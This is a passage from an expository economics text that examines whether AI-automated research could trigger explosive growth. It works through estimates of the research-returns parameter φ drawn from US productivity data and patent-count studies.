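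Davidson and colleagues take the β of 3.1 from US productivity growth, the 0.2 from the history of computer chips and the value of about 1 from improvements in AI software. With these values, the four terms add up to about 7.5 if AI does everything, so the threshold would be about 13 per cent if AI did the same share of tasks in all four areas. The terms for software and hardware research add up to 6, so if AI worked only in those two areas, the threshold would be one sixth, or 17 per cent.

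These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because the β for hardware is only 0.2. If it were 1, the threshold for all four areas would rise from 13 to 29 per cent. Raising the β for general research even to 10, which would put φ at −9, would increase the threshold only to 14 per cent. The value of φ for computer chips therefore matters much more here than the value for the US economy, although the value for the economy has received far more attention.

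Just above the threshold, growth accelerates slowly at first, because each loop returns only slightly more than went in. Davidson and colleagues simulate a case well above the threshold, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Fully automating software research alone contributes 1 to the sum if its β is 1, which is only enough for steady growth. The 5 per cent elsewhere raises the sum to about 1.3. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

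### Negative values that still allow an explosion

Suppose AI does all general research, but software and hardware do not progress and people still produce all ordinary output. The same condition then reduces to 1.5/β_G > 1, so general research could explode by itself if β_G is below 1.5, which means φ must be above about −0.5. Capital accumulation has raised k from 1 in the earlier loop to 1.5, so a mildly negative φ would no longer prevent an explosion. A φ of −2.1 still would, because 1.5/β_G would be only 0.48.

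Le Van and colleagues' model leads to the same boundary, although it isn't about AI. In their economy, a larger knowledge stock can directly make research harder, but it also raises output, part of which pays for more research. If research output is proportional to research spending and capital's share of income is one third, the balanced growth rate given by their formula rises towards infinity as φ approaches −0.5 from below.

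When both capital and knowledge grow, proving that growth reaches infinity at a finite date is also harder, because each stock depends on the other. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in such a proof in a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones later published a simpler proof, which he had obtained from ChatGPT, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

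If AI and other machines can produce all ordinary output, a lower φ delays the growth explosion but does not prevent it. The term f_Y then equals one, so any positive contribution from automated research pushes the sum over the threshold. Even with β_G at 100, general research would contribute 0.015, which is enough. Machines produce output, some of that output can be invested in more machines, and this cycle can sustain steady growth without any new ideas. Each new idea then raises the growth rate permanently, however hard it was to find.

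This result assumes that output needs only labour and capital. If output also needs land or energy in fixed supply, doubling the number of machines less than doubles output, so f_Y contributes less than one even at full automation, and φ matters again.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The thresholds of 13 and 17 per cent assume that more AI labour always helps by the same percentage, however much there already is. But people may still have to do some tasks that the rest of the work depends on. An unlimited supply of programmers would not speed up a project much if every result had to wait for the same human reviewer.

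Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks that complement one another. He makes the ease of replacing one task with another a parameter, which he sets at 0.61. Values below one mean that more work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above

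(1/h)^(1/(1 − 0.61))

times what the human researchers could achieve alone. This limit is about 6 if people must do half of the tasks, about 370 if they must do a tenth, and about 134,000 if they must do a hundredth. If automation stopped at any of these points, research would speed up considerably, but the speed-up would eventually run out.

An explosion therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI labour must grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. If a 1 per cent rise in A increases AI labour by e per cent and reduces the human-only share by m per cent, Tadepalli's conditions are

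λ · e/β > 1 and λ · m/(0.39 · β) > 1

The condition on e is the earlier one with k equal to e. The condition on m is new and must hold however high e is. Using data on AI progress, Tadepalli estimates the left-hand sides at 1.07 for AI labour (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the human-only share (0.60 to 8.22). Both estimates are very uncertain. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations.

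These estimates suggest that the supply of AI labour is more likely than the remaining human tasks to prevent an explosion. However, the evidence on human tasks is indirect. Tadepalli infers how quickly their share is shrinking from the length of tasks AI can complete, and has to assume how the lengths of research tasks are distributed. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training new models. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that an explosion would be impossible if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

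The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) describe a case in which growth stays balanced even though automation eventually reaches almost every task. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. If this fraction is 10 per cent, a constant workforce can put 11 per cent more labour into each remaining task every year. That supports steady exponential growth, but no acceleration. According to the slides, this result holds only in the very long run, as automation approaches 100 per cent, so it may have little relevance to modern economies.

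Davidson and colleagues reply to the bottleneck objection by arguing that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks faster as AI improves faster, so the fraction of tasks automated each year is not constant. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes the more modest claim that rapid automation of most tasks could cause a short surge in growth even if the rest still required people. Epoch AI calls this surge "explosive growth", but it would not continue indefinitely and so would not count as an explosion by the thresholds above.

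Neither reply shows that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the others.

### Does growth have to reach infinity?

A model in which knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date is hard to take literally. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* lists this prediction among the standard objections to explosive growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed greatly since 1960.

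Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. He compares the models to exponential models of population growth, which can be accurate for a long time before crowding or food shortages matter. An explosive model could likewise be useful if it described a large increase in AI capabilities before some limit took over. The threshold would then indicate whether growth accelerates for a while, and other facts would determine where it stops.

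His more fundamental criticism concerns the power law. When the exponent on A is exactly one, growth is exponential. With any higher exponent, A reaches infinity at a finite date. This makes it seem as if there were nothing in between, but there is:

dA/dt = A · log(A)

Here the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A increases. So A eventually outgrows every exponential, but it remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that this could happen if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of that number. He admits that only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and that the rising difficulty of research could easily take growth outside that range.

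The example shows how estimates of φ could mislead. Someone who fitted a power law to any short stretch of this growth would find an exponent above one and wrongly predict that it would reach infinity on a particular date. An estimate could also wrongly rule out a singularity, because research that shows diminishing returns today could have increasing returns later. Ord therefore treats an exponent above one as limited evidence for a singularity, and an exponent below one as limited evidence against it.

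Ord also argues that these equations ignore the time each round of improvement takes. In the equations, a discovery immediately makes all further research faster. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity in finite time, whatever the value of φ.

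For A to reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers working on faster chips. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total would grow without limit, but so slowly that a million rounds would take about 14 years. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite one.

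Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself within seconds, but he expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues also see long training runs, which can currently take three months or more, as a possible limit. They mention improving an existing model after its initial training as one way around this limit, but do not know how far that could go.

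If generation times reach a minimum and each round improves A by a fixed percentage, growth first accelerates and then settles at a fast exponential rate. Ord finds it plausible that growth would follow this path and then plateau as AI approaches some upper limit.

Growth could still become unmanageable with a minimum generation time. In the earlier example with φ = 0.8 and λ = 1, A remains finite at every date if discoveries improve the AI researchers only once a year. But once growth reaches 100 per cent a year, it rises to about 174 per cent the next year, 390 per cent the year after and 1,390 per cent the year after that. Ord warns that growth could be dangerous even without accelerating. If AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

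## What value does US productivity growth imply?

Estimates of φ for the US economy rest mainly on two trends. Research effort has grown many times over, while productivity growth has stayed roughly the same or slowed. These trends are strong evidence against φ = 1, but it is much harder to tell from them how far φ is below 1.

### Growth did not accelerate

This contrast was the basis of Charles Jones's 1995 argument against Romer's model, in which more researchers should produce faster growth.

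The 2017 working paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) makes the same comparison with data going back to the 1930s. It measures research effort as US investment in intellectual property, most of which is R&D, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. By this measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half. If φ and λ were both one, productivity growth would also have risen 23-fold.

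With crowding, the prediction is less extreme but still wrong. A 23-fold increase in effort would make growth 4.8 times as fast if λ = 0.5, and 2.2 times as fast if λ = 0.25. The value φ = 1 could hold only if something else steadily slowed growth over the same decades.

In the late 1990s several economists, including Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, defended φ = 1 in a different way. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, and each product may need its own researchers. Growth would then depend on the number of researchers per product. If the number of products rose 23-fold along with the number of researchers, each product would have as many researchers as before, and steady growth would be consistent with φ = 1 for every product.

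Bloom and his co-authors looked for this pattern in individual firms listed on US stock markets, using growth in sales, market value, workforce or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms, at an average of around 10 per cent a year, so spreading researchers across more firms cannot explain the national trend.

Estimates of β from the firm data range from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on the measure of growth. With λ = 1, φ would be between 0.1 and −0.8, well below one but well above the estimates for the whole economy. These figures are rough, because a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to its research, and the main sample excludes decades in which a firm shrank.

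### Steady growth that cannot last

Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, asked how US growth had stayed so steady while research effort rose so fast. He counted the scientists and engineers doing R&D in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, reasoning that American firms can use ideas from all five countries. The number of these researchers grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1993, or about eightfold.

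Employment in the five countries grew by only 1.2 per cent a year, so most of the increase came from a rising share of workers in research. The share was still below 1 per cent in 1993, but it cannot rise forever. Jones therefore distinguishes a balanced growth path, which could continue indefinitely, from a "constant growth path", on which growth rates are steady for the time being. In his view, the United States was on a constant growth path.

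US output per hour grew by 2 per cent a year over the period. Assuming a constant growth path, Jones attributes 0.97 percentage points of this to the rising share of researchers, 0.63 to longer schooling and 0.32 to growth in the workforce of the five countries. Only workforce growth could continue indefinitely. Once schooling and the share of researchers levelled off, output growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 per cent a year, provided the workforce kept growing.

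The fall could take a long time. Jones supposes that the share of researchers stops rising and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year. With r = 0.2, productivity growth of 1.46 per cent would then take 13 years to halve if λ = 1 and 51 years if λ = 0.25. The data may therefore show no obvious sign that an economy is far from its long-run growth rate.

We can still use such a period to estimate r, because the formula r = g_A/g_S requires only that both growth rates are steady over the period. Jones's measure of productivity grew by 1.46 per cent a year and research effort by 4.83 per cent, which gives an r of 0.30. With λ = 1, β is 3.3 and φ is −2.3.

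### Calculating φ from growth rates

Economists can apply the same method to the data of Bloom and his co-authors. When both growth rates are steady, the balanced-growth condition can be rearranged as

β = λ · g_S/g_A

Erdil and colleagues calculate that US research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while TFP grew by 1.41 per cent. With λ = 1, β is therefore 5.15/1.41 = 3.65, φ is −2.65 and r is 0.27.

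In the journal version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated a slightly smaller β. Erdil and his co-authors give the central estimate as 3.1, which puts φ at −2.1.

One reason for the difference is that Bloom and his co-authors do not assume steady productivity growth. They calculate how fast research productivity fell and divide this by the growth rate of A. If productivity growth is itself falling by a fraction s each year, research productivity falls by λ · g_S + s, and the formula becomes

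β = (λ · g_S + s)/g_A

In the working paper, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s, and TFP grew by about 1.5 per cent a year. The TFP growth rate fell each year by about 0.8 per cent of its level. So β is (4.3 + 0.8)/1.5 = 3.4. Leaving out the slowdown would give 2.9.

Counting the slowdown therefore raises β, so it cannot explain why the published estimate is lower than 3.65. The longer period can explain the difference, because effort grew more slowly when measured from the 1930s than from 1948. The estimate also fell from 3.4 in the working paper to 3.1 in the journal version. Bloom and his co-authors use averages over whole decades, which makes their formula an approximation, but Erdil and his co-authors find that this changes β by only a few per cent.

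### The unit of productivity

The value of φ also depends on the unit used to measure A. Economists can express a rise in TFP as an increase in effective labour. If labour accounts for two thirds of output, a 1.5 per cent increase in effective labour raises output by 1 per cent, so productivity measured this way grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP.

If we treat the 1.41 per cent above as ordinary TFP growth, converting it to labour units raises it to 2.1 per cent. With λ = 1, β then falls from 3.65 to 2.4 and φ rises from −2.65 to −1.4, even though the history of research is the same.

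The sign of φ can depend on the units used to measure A. At λ = 0.35, φ is −0.28 with ordinary TFP and 0.15 in labour units. But β is positive in both units, so the conclusion that percentage growth gets harder does not depend on which is used. Output forecasts do not depend on it either, because a given percentage rise in A raises output by less when A is measured in labour units.

Jones (2002) estimated an r of 0.30 using labour units. In ordinary TFP units, that would be about 0.20, so his estimate is less similar to the later 0.27 than it looks.

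### How crowding changes the answer

All the values of φ close to −2 assume that λ is one. The table shows how φ changes if λ is lower. The middle column uses the growth rates for 1948 to 2014 and assumes steady productivity growth. The right-hand column uses the working paper's figures from the 1930s and includes the slowdown.

| λ | φ with steady growth | φ with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −2.4 |
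| 0.75 | −1.74 | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | −1.0 |
| 0.27 | about 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.1 |

With steady growth, the same data can therefore be consistent with either severe fishing out or a modest benefit from earlier knowledge, depending on how strong crowding is. If crowding is strong, duplication wasted most of the increase in research effort. The effective increase was then small, so growth could have stayed steady without research becoming much harder.

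Including the slowdown lowers the estimate of φ when λ is small. The rise in research effort then explains little, and the model attributes the fall in productivity growth to research becoming harder.

This effect is much stronger in Jones's 2002 regressions, which cover 1950 to 1993. His estimate of r is 0.178 at λ = 1, 0.123 at λ = 0.5 and 0.076 at λ = 0.25. The corresponding values of φ are −4.6, −3.1 and −2.3, so φ is far below zero even with strong crowding. The formula with s reproduces all three if productivity growth was falling by about 3.5 per cent of its own level each year, a rate that would halve it in 20 years.

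The implied values therefore depend heavily on how one interprets the productivity slowdown that began in the 1970s. Jones favours the higher values of r if the slowdown was partly measurement error, and the lower ones if it was real and λ is small. Even a real slowdown might have had causes other than the difficulty of research, in which case the regressions would underestimate φ.

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for assuming λ = 1. Dividing research spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. Crowding may also be weaker when research expands gradually than when it suddenly doubles. Finally, economists have not agreed on a value, and some have considered values above one. When Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculations with λ = 0.75, research productivity still falls by 4.1 per cent a year.

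This is enough to support the paper's main conclusion, but not to establish a particular value of φ. Adjusting for wages may correct for a decline in researchers' talent, but it doesn't correct for two equally talented teams making the same discovery.

There is some direct evidence that λ is below one. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines published estimates of the crowding effect, which differ widely. Erdil and his co-authors describe the result as showing fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. This makes λ = 1 look like an extreme assumption, and a lower λ would move φ from −2.65 towards zero.

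Using an average λ from other studies of idea production in the US calculation would be risky, because those studies measure output by either patents or TFP, and effort by either spending or the number of researchers. A λ that describes how patents respond to R&D spending may not describe how national productivity responds to a slow increase in researchers over 60 years.

### Estimating both exponents together

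Ideally, we would estimate λ and β from the same data instead of assuming one of them. Erdil and colleagues tried this with data from Bloom et al. They added random shocks to the growth equation, since measured TFP sometimes falls, and looked for the parameter values that made the observed data most likely.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
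| r, if λ is positive | 0.25 | 0.056 |

The best estimate of φ is therefore −4.42, but the range within two standard errors runs from about −9.4 to 0.6. That range includes values at which existing knowledge severely slows further research and values at which it speeds research fairly strongly.

This range is so wide because research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly over the period. The correlation between them is 0.974. Erdil and his co-authors use a rule of thumb for how much information remains when a study tries to separate the effects of two correlated variables:

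effective observations = n · (1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ (rho) is the correlation. With 67 yearly observations, the formula gives 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about three. More years of smooth growth would add little information, because both series would again rise together.

For example, λ = 1 with β = 3.65 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1.83 both predict TFP growth of 1.41 per cent when effort grows by 5.15 per cent. Their predictions differ only when effort departs from its trend. If effort suddenly rose by 20 per cent, TFP growth would be 1.69 per cent under the first pair and 1.54 per cent under the second. That difference of 0.15 percentage points is very hard to detect in a series that also moves for many other reasons, such as recessions.

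Recessions and booms can also bias the estimate of λ. In a boom, measured productivity rises and firms can afford more research, so research may appear to have an immediate effect even when it has none. When Jones left λ free in his 2002 regressions, he got 4.5. He considered this implausibly large and attributed it to the business cycle. Erdil and his co-authors did not correct for the business cycle either, so their λ of 1.33 is weak evidence against crowding.

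The ratio r is much easier to estimate. If λ is higher, β must also be higher to match the same growth rates, so their errors largely cancel out in the ratio. Erdil and his co-authors checked this by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. The median r was 0.251 after they excluded six samples in which λ was negative, which would mean that research slowed progress. The range within two standard errors is 0.14 to 0.36, well below the value of one needed for the simplest feedback loop to explode.

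So the record says far more about whether research that builds only on TFP could set off an explosion than about φ itself.

### What if measured research had no effect?

The estimate of r depends on leaving out the cases in which λ was negative. With all 100 included, its standard error rises from 0.056 to 17.4. Erdil and his co-authors also tested whether λ could be zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity. They could not reject this at the usual 5 per cent level. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if λ were zero, chance alone would produce evidence at least this strong about 13 per cent of the time.

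This also weakens the estimate from growth rates. Dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives 0.27 for any series that grew by 5.15 per cent a year, even one unrelated to productivity. The small standard error for r therefore measures only the uncertainty within a model that already assumes research affects productivity.

The failed test does not show that research is useless, because the data have so little independent variation that the test could easily miss a real effect. Erdil and his co-authors conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised US productivity must do so for other reasons.

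Jones's 2002 paper cites studies estimating that an extra dollar of R&D raises annual output by 20 to 50 cents. The United States was then spending 2 to 2.5 per cent of its output on R&D. Multiplying these figures suggests that research added between 0.4 and 1.25 percentage points to annual growth. Official US estimates were closer to 0.2 points, partly because they excluded federally funded research and assumed that the value of past R&D declines over time.

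If research caused only part of TFP growth, r is even lower than 0.27, and so further from one. For instance, if research contributed 0.4 percentage points, dividing that by the 5.15 per cent growth in research effort would give an r of about 0.08.

An error in the research series could raise the estimate of r to one only if true research effort grew by just 1.41 per cent a year, as fast as TFP. At that rate, effort would have risen about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014, whereas measured effort rose more than 27-fold. Critics dispute how Bloom and his co-authors count research, but for r to be one, the series would have to overstate the increase by a factor of about 11.

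A slow fall in δ, perhaps from more paperwork or worse incentives, could also make the estimates of r and φ too low. With λ = 1, δ would have to fall by about 3.7 per cent a year, halving roughly every 19 years, for the true r to be one and the true φ to be zero rather than −2.65. If δ fell more slowly, r would still be below one, but φ would be less negative than estimated. Whether δ fell at all cannot be determined from the two national growth rates.

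## Why do studies of patents find values near one?

Studies that count patents usually find a φ near one, the value in Romer's model, whereas US productivity growth implies a φ of about −2.1 if λ is one. The patent studies use the number of new patents in a year as the flow of new ideas and the total of earlier patents as the knowledge stock.

Patents are useful data because each one describes a particular invention, but the patent stock is a sum of past patent flows, which can push estimates of φ towards one whatever the true value is. A 1 per cent increase in patents may also raise productivity by much less than 1 per cent, so a φ of 0.7 for patents can be compatible with a strongly negative φ for productivity.

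### Patents from 16 countries

Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000), in *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, studied US patents granted to inventors from 16 other OECD countries. Foreign inventors paid around $100,000 for US protection, so they had reason to apply only for inventions with commercial value. For each country and year from 1973 to 1993, Porter and Stern compared the number of scientists and engineers in research with the number of patents three years later. Their basic equation is the idea production function in logarithms:

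ln(new patents) = country effect + year effect + λ · ln(researchers) + φ · ln(patent stock)

The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as a tendency to patent more. The year effect absorbs anything that changes patenting equally in all countries, such as a backlog at the US patent office.

| What the regression controls for | λ | φ | Exponent on other countries' stock |
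|---|---|---|---|
| Country and year | 0.48 | 1.19 | – |
| A time trend and each country's GDP in 1967 | 0.39 | 0.84 | – |
| Country only | 0.85 | 0.02 | – |
| Country and other countries' patent stock | 0.81 | 1.03 | −1.05 |

In the first row, a country whose stock doubles gets about 2.3 times as many new patents from the same number of researchers. Porter and Stern conclude that Romer's assumption holds within countries.

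Without any control for time, however, φ falls to 0.02. They attribute this to inventions elsewhere, which make patents harder to obtain because a patent requires an idea that is new to the whole world. When they add the patent stock of all other countries, its exponent is −1.05, which cancels the domestic benefit. At face value, if every country's stock doubled, the same researchers would produce about 1 per cent fewer patents. The φ in Romer's model describes knowledge that everyone can use, so the relevant figure from this regression would be close to zero. The value near one measures what a country gains when its patent stock grows relative to those of other countries.

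The negative effect of foreign patents is not robust, though. When Porter and Stern use only observations after 1980, the exponent becomes 0.36 with a standard error of 0.45, which is consistent with no effect.

Jeffrey Furman joined Porter and Stern for *The Determinants of National Innovative Capacity* (2002), which also uses GDP per head as a measure of a country's knowledge. This measure has the advantage of not being a sum of past patents. But it also rises with capital and education, and its exponent is not directly comparable with the exponent on a patent stock.

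### A US time series

Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, estimated φ for the United States alone, using data from 1948 to 1997. They measured the flow of ideas by the number of patent applications from US inventors. They preferred applications to grants because the patent office's workload and budget affect when it grants a patent. In 1979, for instance, grants fell sharply because the office lacked the money to print approved patents.

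Their knowledge stock includes applications by foreign inventors as well, since US researchers can learn from both. They assume that it loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and report that lower rates make little difference. Leaving out constants and short-run movements, their estimate is

ln(new patents) = 1.44 · ln(patent stock) + 0.21 · ln(researchers) − 0.023 · years

When they count only domestic patents in the stock, φ is about one. They attribute the higher figure to the larger pool of knowledge that foreign patents provide.

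According to the last term of the equation, the same researchers, with the same stock of patents, produced 2.3 per cent fewer patents each year. Abdih and Joutz, following Griliches, suggest that inventors patented a smaller share of their inventions as the patent system became more expensive to use. But the decline could also be due to fishing out. The patent stock grew by 1.9 per cent a year, so a φ lower by 2.3/1.9, or about 1.2, would have produced the same average decline. Attributing the whole trend to accumulated knowledge would reduce φ from 1.44 to about 0.2.

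A φ of 1.44 would by itself allow growth to explode with a fixed number of researchers, but the downward trend in the fitted equation prevents this at ordinary growth rates. With constant research effort, the benefit of extra knowledge would outweigh the trend only if the stock grew by more than about 5 per cent a year.

### The average across studies

Other estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several, including a range of 0.1 to 0.83 from Gong and colleagues' study of the United States and Germany.

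In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) combined the estimates in this literature. A meta-analysis like theirs first calculates a weighted average of the estimates, then checks for publication bias, which arises when studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Finally, it uses a regression to identify which features of a study are associated with higher or lower estimates.

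Neves puts the average φ at about 0.8, close to one, and says that he and Sequeira found no evidence of publication bias. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), gave a confidence interval that extended above one, so the average alone did not rule out Romer's value.

In the published version, estimates tend to be higher when a study allows for knowledge from abroad, and lower when it covers only rich economies, uses regional data, or measures knowledge by something other than the patent stock. The working paper also found higher estimates in studies that controlled for time effects, and lower estimates in studies that covered more countries or used instrumental variables. The instrumental variables method tries to isolate changes in knowledge that do not result from changes in patenting.

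The working paper linked industrial data to lower estimates, but Neves later described them as linked to higher ones. The effect of measuring knowledge by patents is more stable and appears in both versions.

The absence of publication bias suggests that the published results are not a skewed selection, but it does not rule out an error shared by most of the studies, which averaging their estimates would not remove.

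### A stock made from its own flow

Suppose a country's yearly patents, F, have grown at a constant rate g for a long time. The sum of its past patents, P, then grows at the same rate, because

P = F/g, and therefore ln(F) = ln(P) + ln(g)

A regression of the flow on the stock gives an exponent of exactly one. If the stock loses a fraction d of its value each year, then P = F/(g + d), and the exponent is still one. This holds whatever the reason for the growth in patenting. Even if patents had grown only because firms hired more lawyers, the stock would have grown with them.

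Adding researchers to the regression doesn't solve the problem because, as with the productivity data, λ and φ can't be estimated separately when growth is steady. Suppose φ is really zero, λ is 0.5, and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year. Patents then grow by 2 per cent a year, and eventually the stock does too. But λ = 0.25 with φ = 0.5 would fit these data just as well, as would λ = 0 with φ = 1.

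The country and year fixed effects in Porter and Stern's equation deal with part of this. Large countries have many old patents and many new ones, and the country effects prevent this from counting as evidence for a high φ. The year effects remove growth that all countries share. But if patenting grows faster in one country than in another for any reason, the faster country's stock grows faster too, and this will appear in the regression as an effect of knowledge.

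The estimated exponent can even exceed one, because Porter and Stern's patent stocks start only in the early 1970s. If patents in two countries grow by 2 and 4 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to past knowledge, the annual flow in the faster country rises by 47 per cent relative to the other over 20 years. The faster country's stock rises by only 24 per cent relative to the other's if each stock contains three years of patents at the start and 23 at the end. With country and year effects, and no difference in research effort, the regression would give a φ of about 1.8.

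The short history also helps explain why φ fell sharply without a control for time. If a country had the same number of patents every year, its measured stock would rise almost eightfold, from three years of patents to 23, while its flow stayed flat. The regression would show no benefit from past knowledge. Adding the stock of other countries could correct for this, since that stock also starts near zero. Its exponent of about −1 may therefore reflect this arithmetic more than a rising bar. When Porter and Stern let old patents lose 20 per cent of their value each year, which makes the starting date less important, the foreign exponent shrinks to −0.47. φ remains at 0.86, but a stock that loses value is still proportional to its flow when the flow grows at a constant rate.

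Abdih and Joutz used a cointegration method to address a different problem, which is that two series that drift upwards can appear related even if they are unrelated. They looked for a combination of the series that stays within a stable range, which unrelated series would normally not have. The method also allows patenting to affect the number of researchers, as well as the reverse.

With a patent stock, though, a stable combination exists by definition. The stock grows at the rate F/P − d. If that rate stays within a stable range, so does F/P, and the logarithms of the flow and the stock will be cointegrated with an exponent of one. Abdih and Joutz conclude that their stock's growth is stable in this sense once they allow for a jump in 1985. When their flow and stock both cover domestic patents, the accounting alone therefore implies an exponent of one, which is what they found.

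Another of their coefficients seems to reflect the same accounting. When applications are 1 per cent above the estimated long-run path, the total stock grows by an extra 0.135 per cent the next year. A stock that loses 15 per cent of its value each year and still grows by 1.9 per cent must receive new applications equal to about 17 per cent of its size. A 1 per cent increase in applications would add about 0.17 per cent to the stock, or somewhat less if only domestic applications increased.

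φ may still be near one, but an estimate near one from these regressions is weak evidence for that, because other values of φ could produce the same estimate. In the meta-analysis, estimates are lower when knowledge is not measured by a patent stock, which fits this explanation. They might also be lower because the alternatives are worse measures of knowledge.

### When patents change their meaning

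Researchers who count patents also assume that a patent represents about the same amount of new knowledge from one decade to the next. Suppose inventors made 100 discoveries a year but filed 3 per cent more patents per discovery each year. The flow and the stock of patents would both grow by 3 per cent, and a regression could estimate φ at one even though the rate of discovery had not changed. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without much connection to research.

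US patent applications grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1948 to 1997, but by 5.1 per cent a year after about 1985. Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner, whose argument Abdih and Joutz discuss, blame legal changes for much of the surge. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court, which made patents easier to obtain and enforce. In the early 1990s Congress made the patent office depend on fees from applicants, which may have encouraged quick and lenient examination.

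Abdih and Joutz think that the surge mostly reflected real invention. They cite the boom in information technology, biotechnology and software, and the use of computers in research. The price of capital goods relative to other goods, which some economists use as a separate sign of technical progress, also fell faster from the 1980s. They also mention that companies shifted their research from basic to applied work, but this supports their case less, because such a shift could produce more patentable results without increasing knowledge as much.

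Their regression allows for a one-time jump in patenting after 1985 and for temporary effects of new rules in the mid-1990s. A single jump cannot account for standards that kept loosening. Porter and Stern's year effects handle this better, if changes in US law affected inventors from all 16 countries equally.

Neither study adjusts for patent quality. Abdih and Joutz say no data exist on how the average quality of US patents changed over the whole postwar period. If average quality declined, the growth of the patent stock overstates the growth of knowledge.

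### Converting patents into productivity

We can compare the φ for patents with the φ for productivity if we know how strongly productivity responds to patents. Leaving out a constant, suppose that

TFP = P^θ

θ (theta) is the percentage by which TFP rises for each 1 per cent increase in the patent stock. TFP then grows at θ times the growth rate of P. Substituting this into the growth-rate equation for patents gives

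growth of TFP = θ · δ · S^λ · P^(−β) = θ · δ · S^λ · TFP^(−β/θ)

The difficulty parameter β for TFP is therefore β for patents divided by θ, while λ stays the same. If φ is 0.7 for patents, β is 0.3. With θ = 0.1, β for TFP is 3 and φ is −2.

| θ | φ for TFP if φ for patents is 0.7 | if it is 0.9 | if it is 1 | if it is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
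| 0.1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | −5 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Existing knowledge can speed up further research when knowledge is measured by patents ("standing on shoulders") but slow it down when knowledge is measured by total factor productivity, or TFP ("fishing out"), because a rise in TFP takes a much larger percentage rise in the number of patents.

If φ is exactly one for patents, it is also one for TFP, since β is zero and dividing it by θ changes nothing. But dividing by a small θ makes small differences from one large. At θ = 0.1, an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 for patents becomes an interval from 0 to 2 for TFP. An average "close to one" is therefore little evidence about productivity unless the estimate is extremely precise.

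Both original studies found θ to be small. Porter and Stern estimate an exponent of 0.05 or 0.06 when they use TFP directly, 0.11 when they use GDP and hold labour and capital constant, and 0.22 when they use GDP and hold only population constant, though the last figure may include the effect of extra capital. Abdih and Joutz estimate 0.108, so doubling the patent stock would raise TFP by about 8 per cent.

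However, their standard error is 0.141, so they cannot rule out a θ of zero. If θ were 0.39, two standard errors above their estimate, a φ of 0.7 for patents would become 0.23 for TFP. Uncertainty about θ alone therefore leaves the sign of φ for TFP undetermined.

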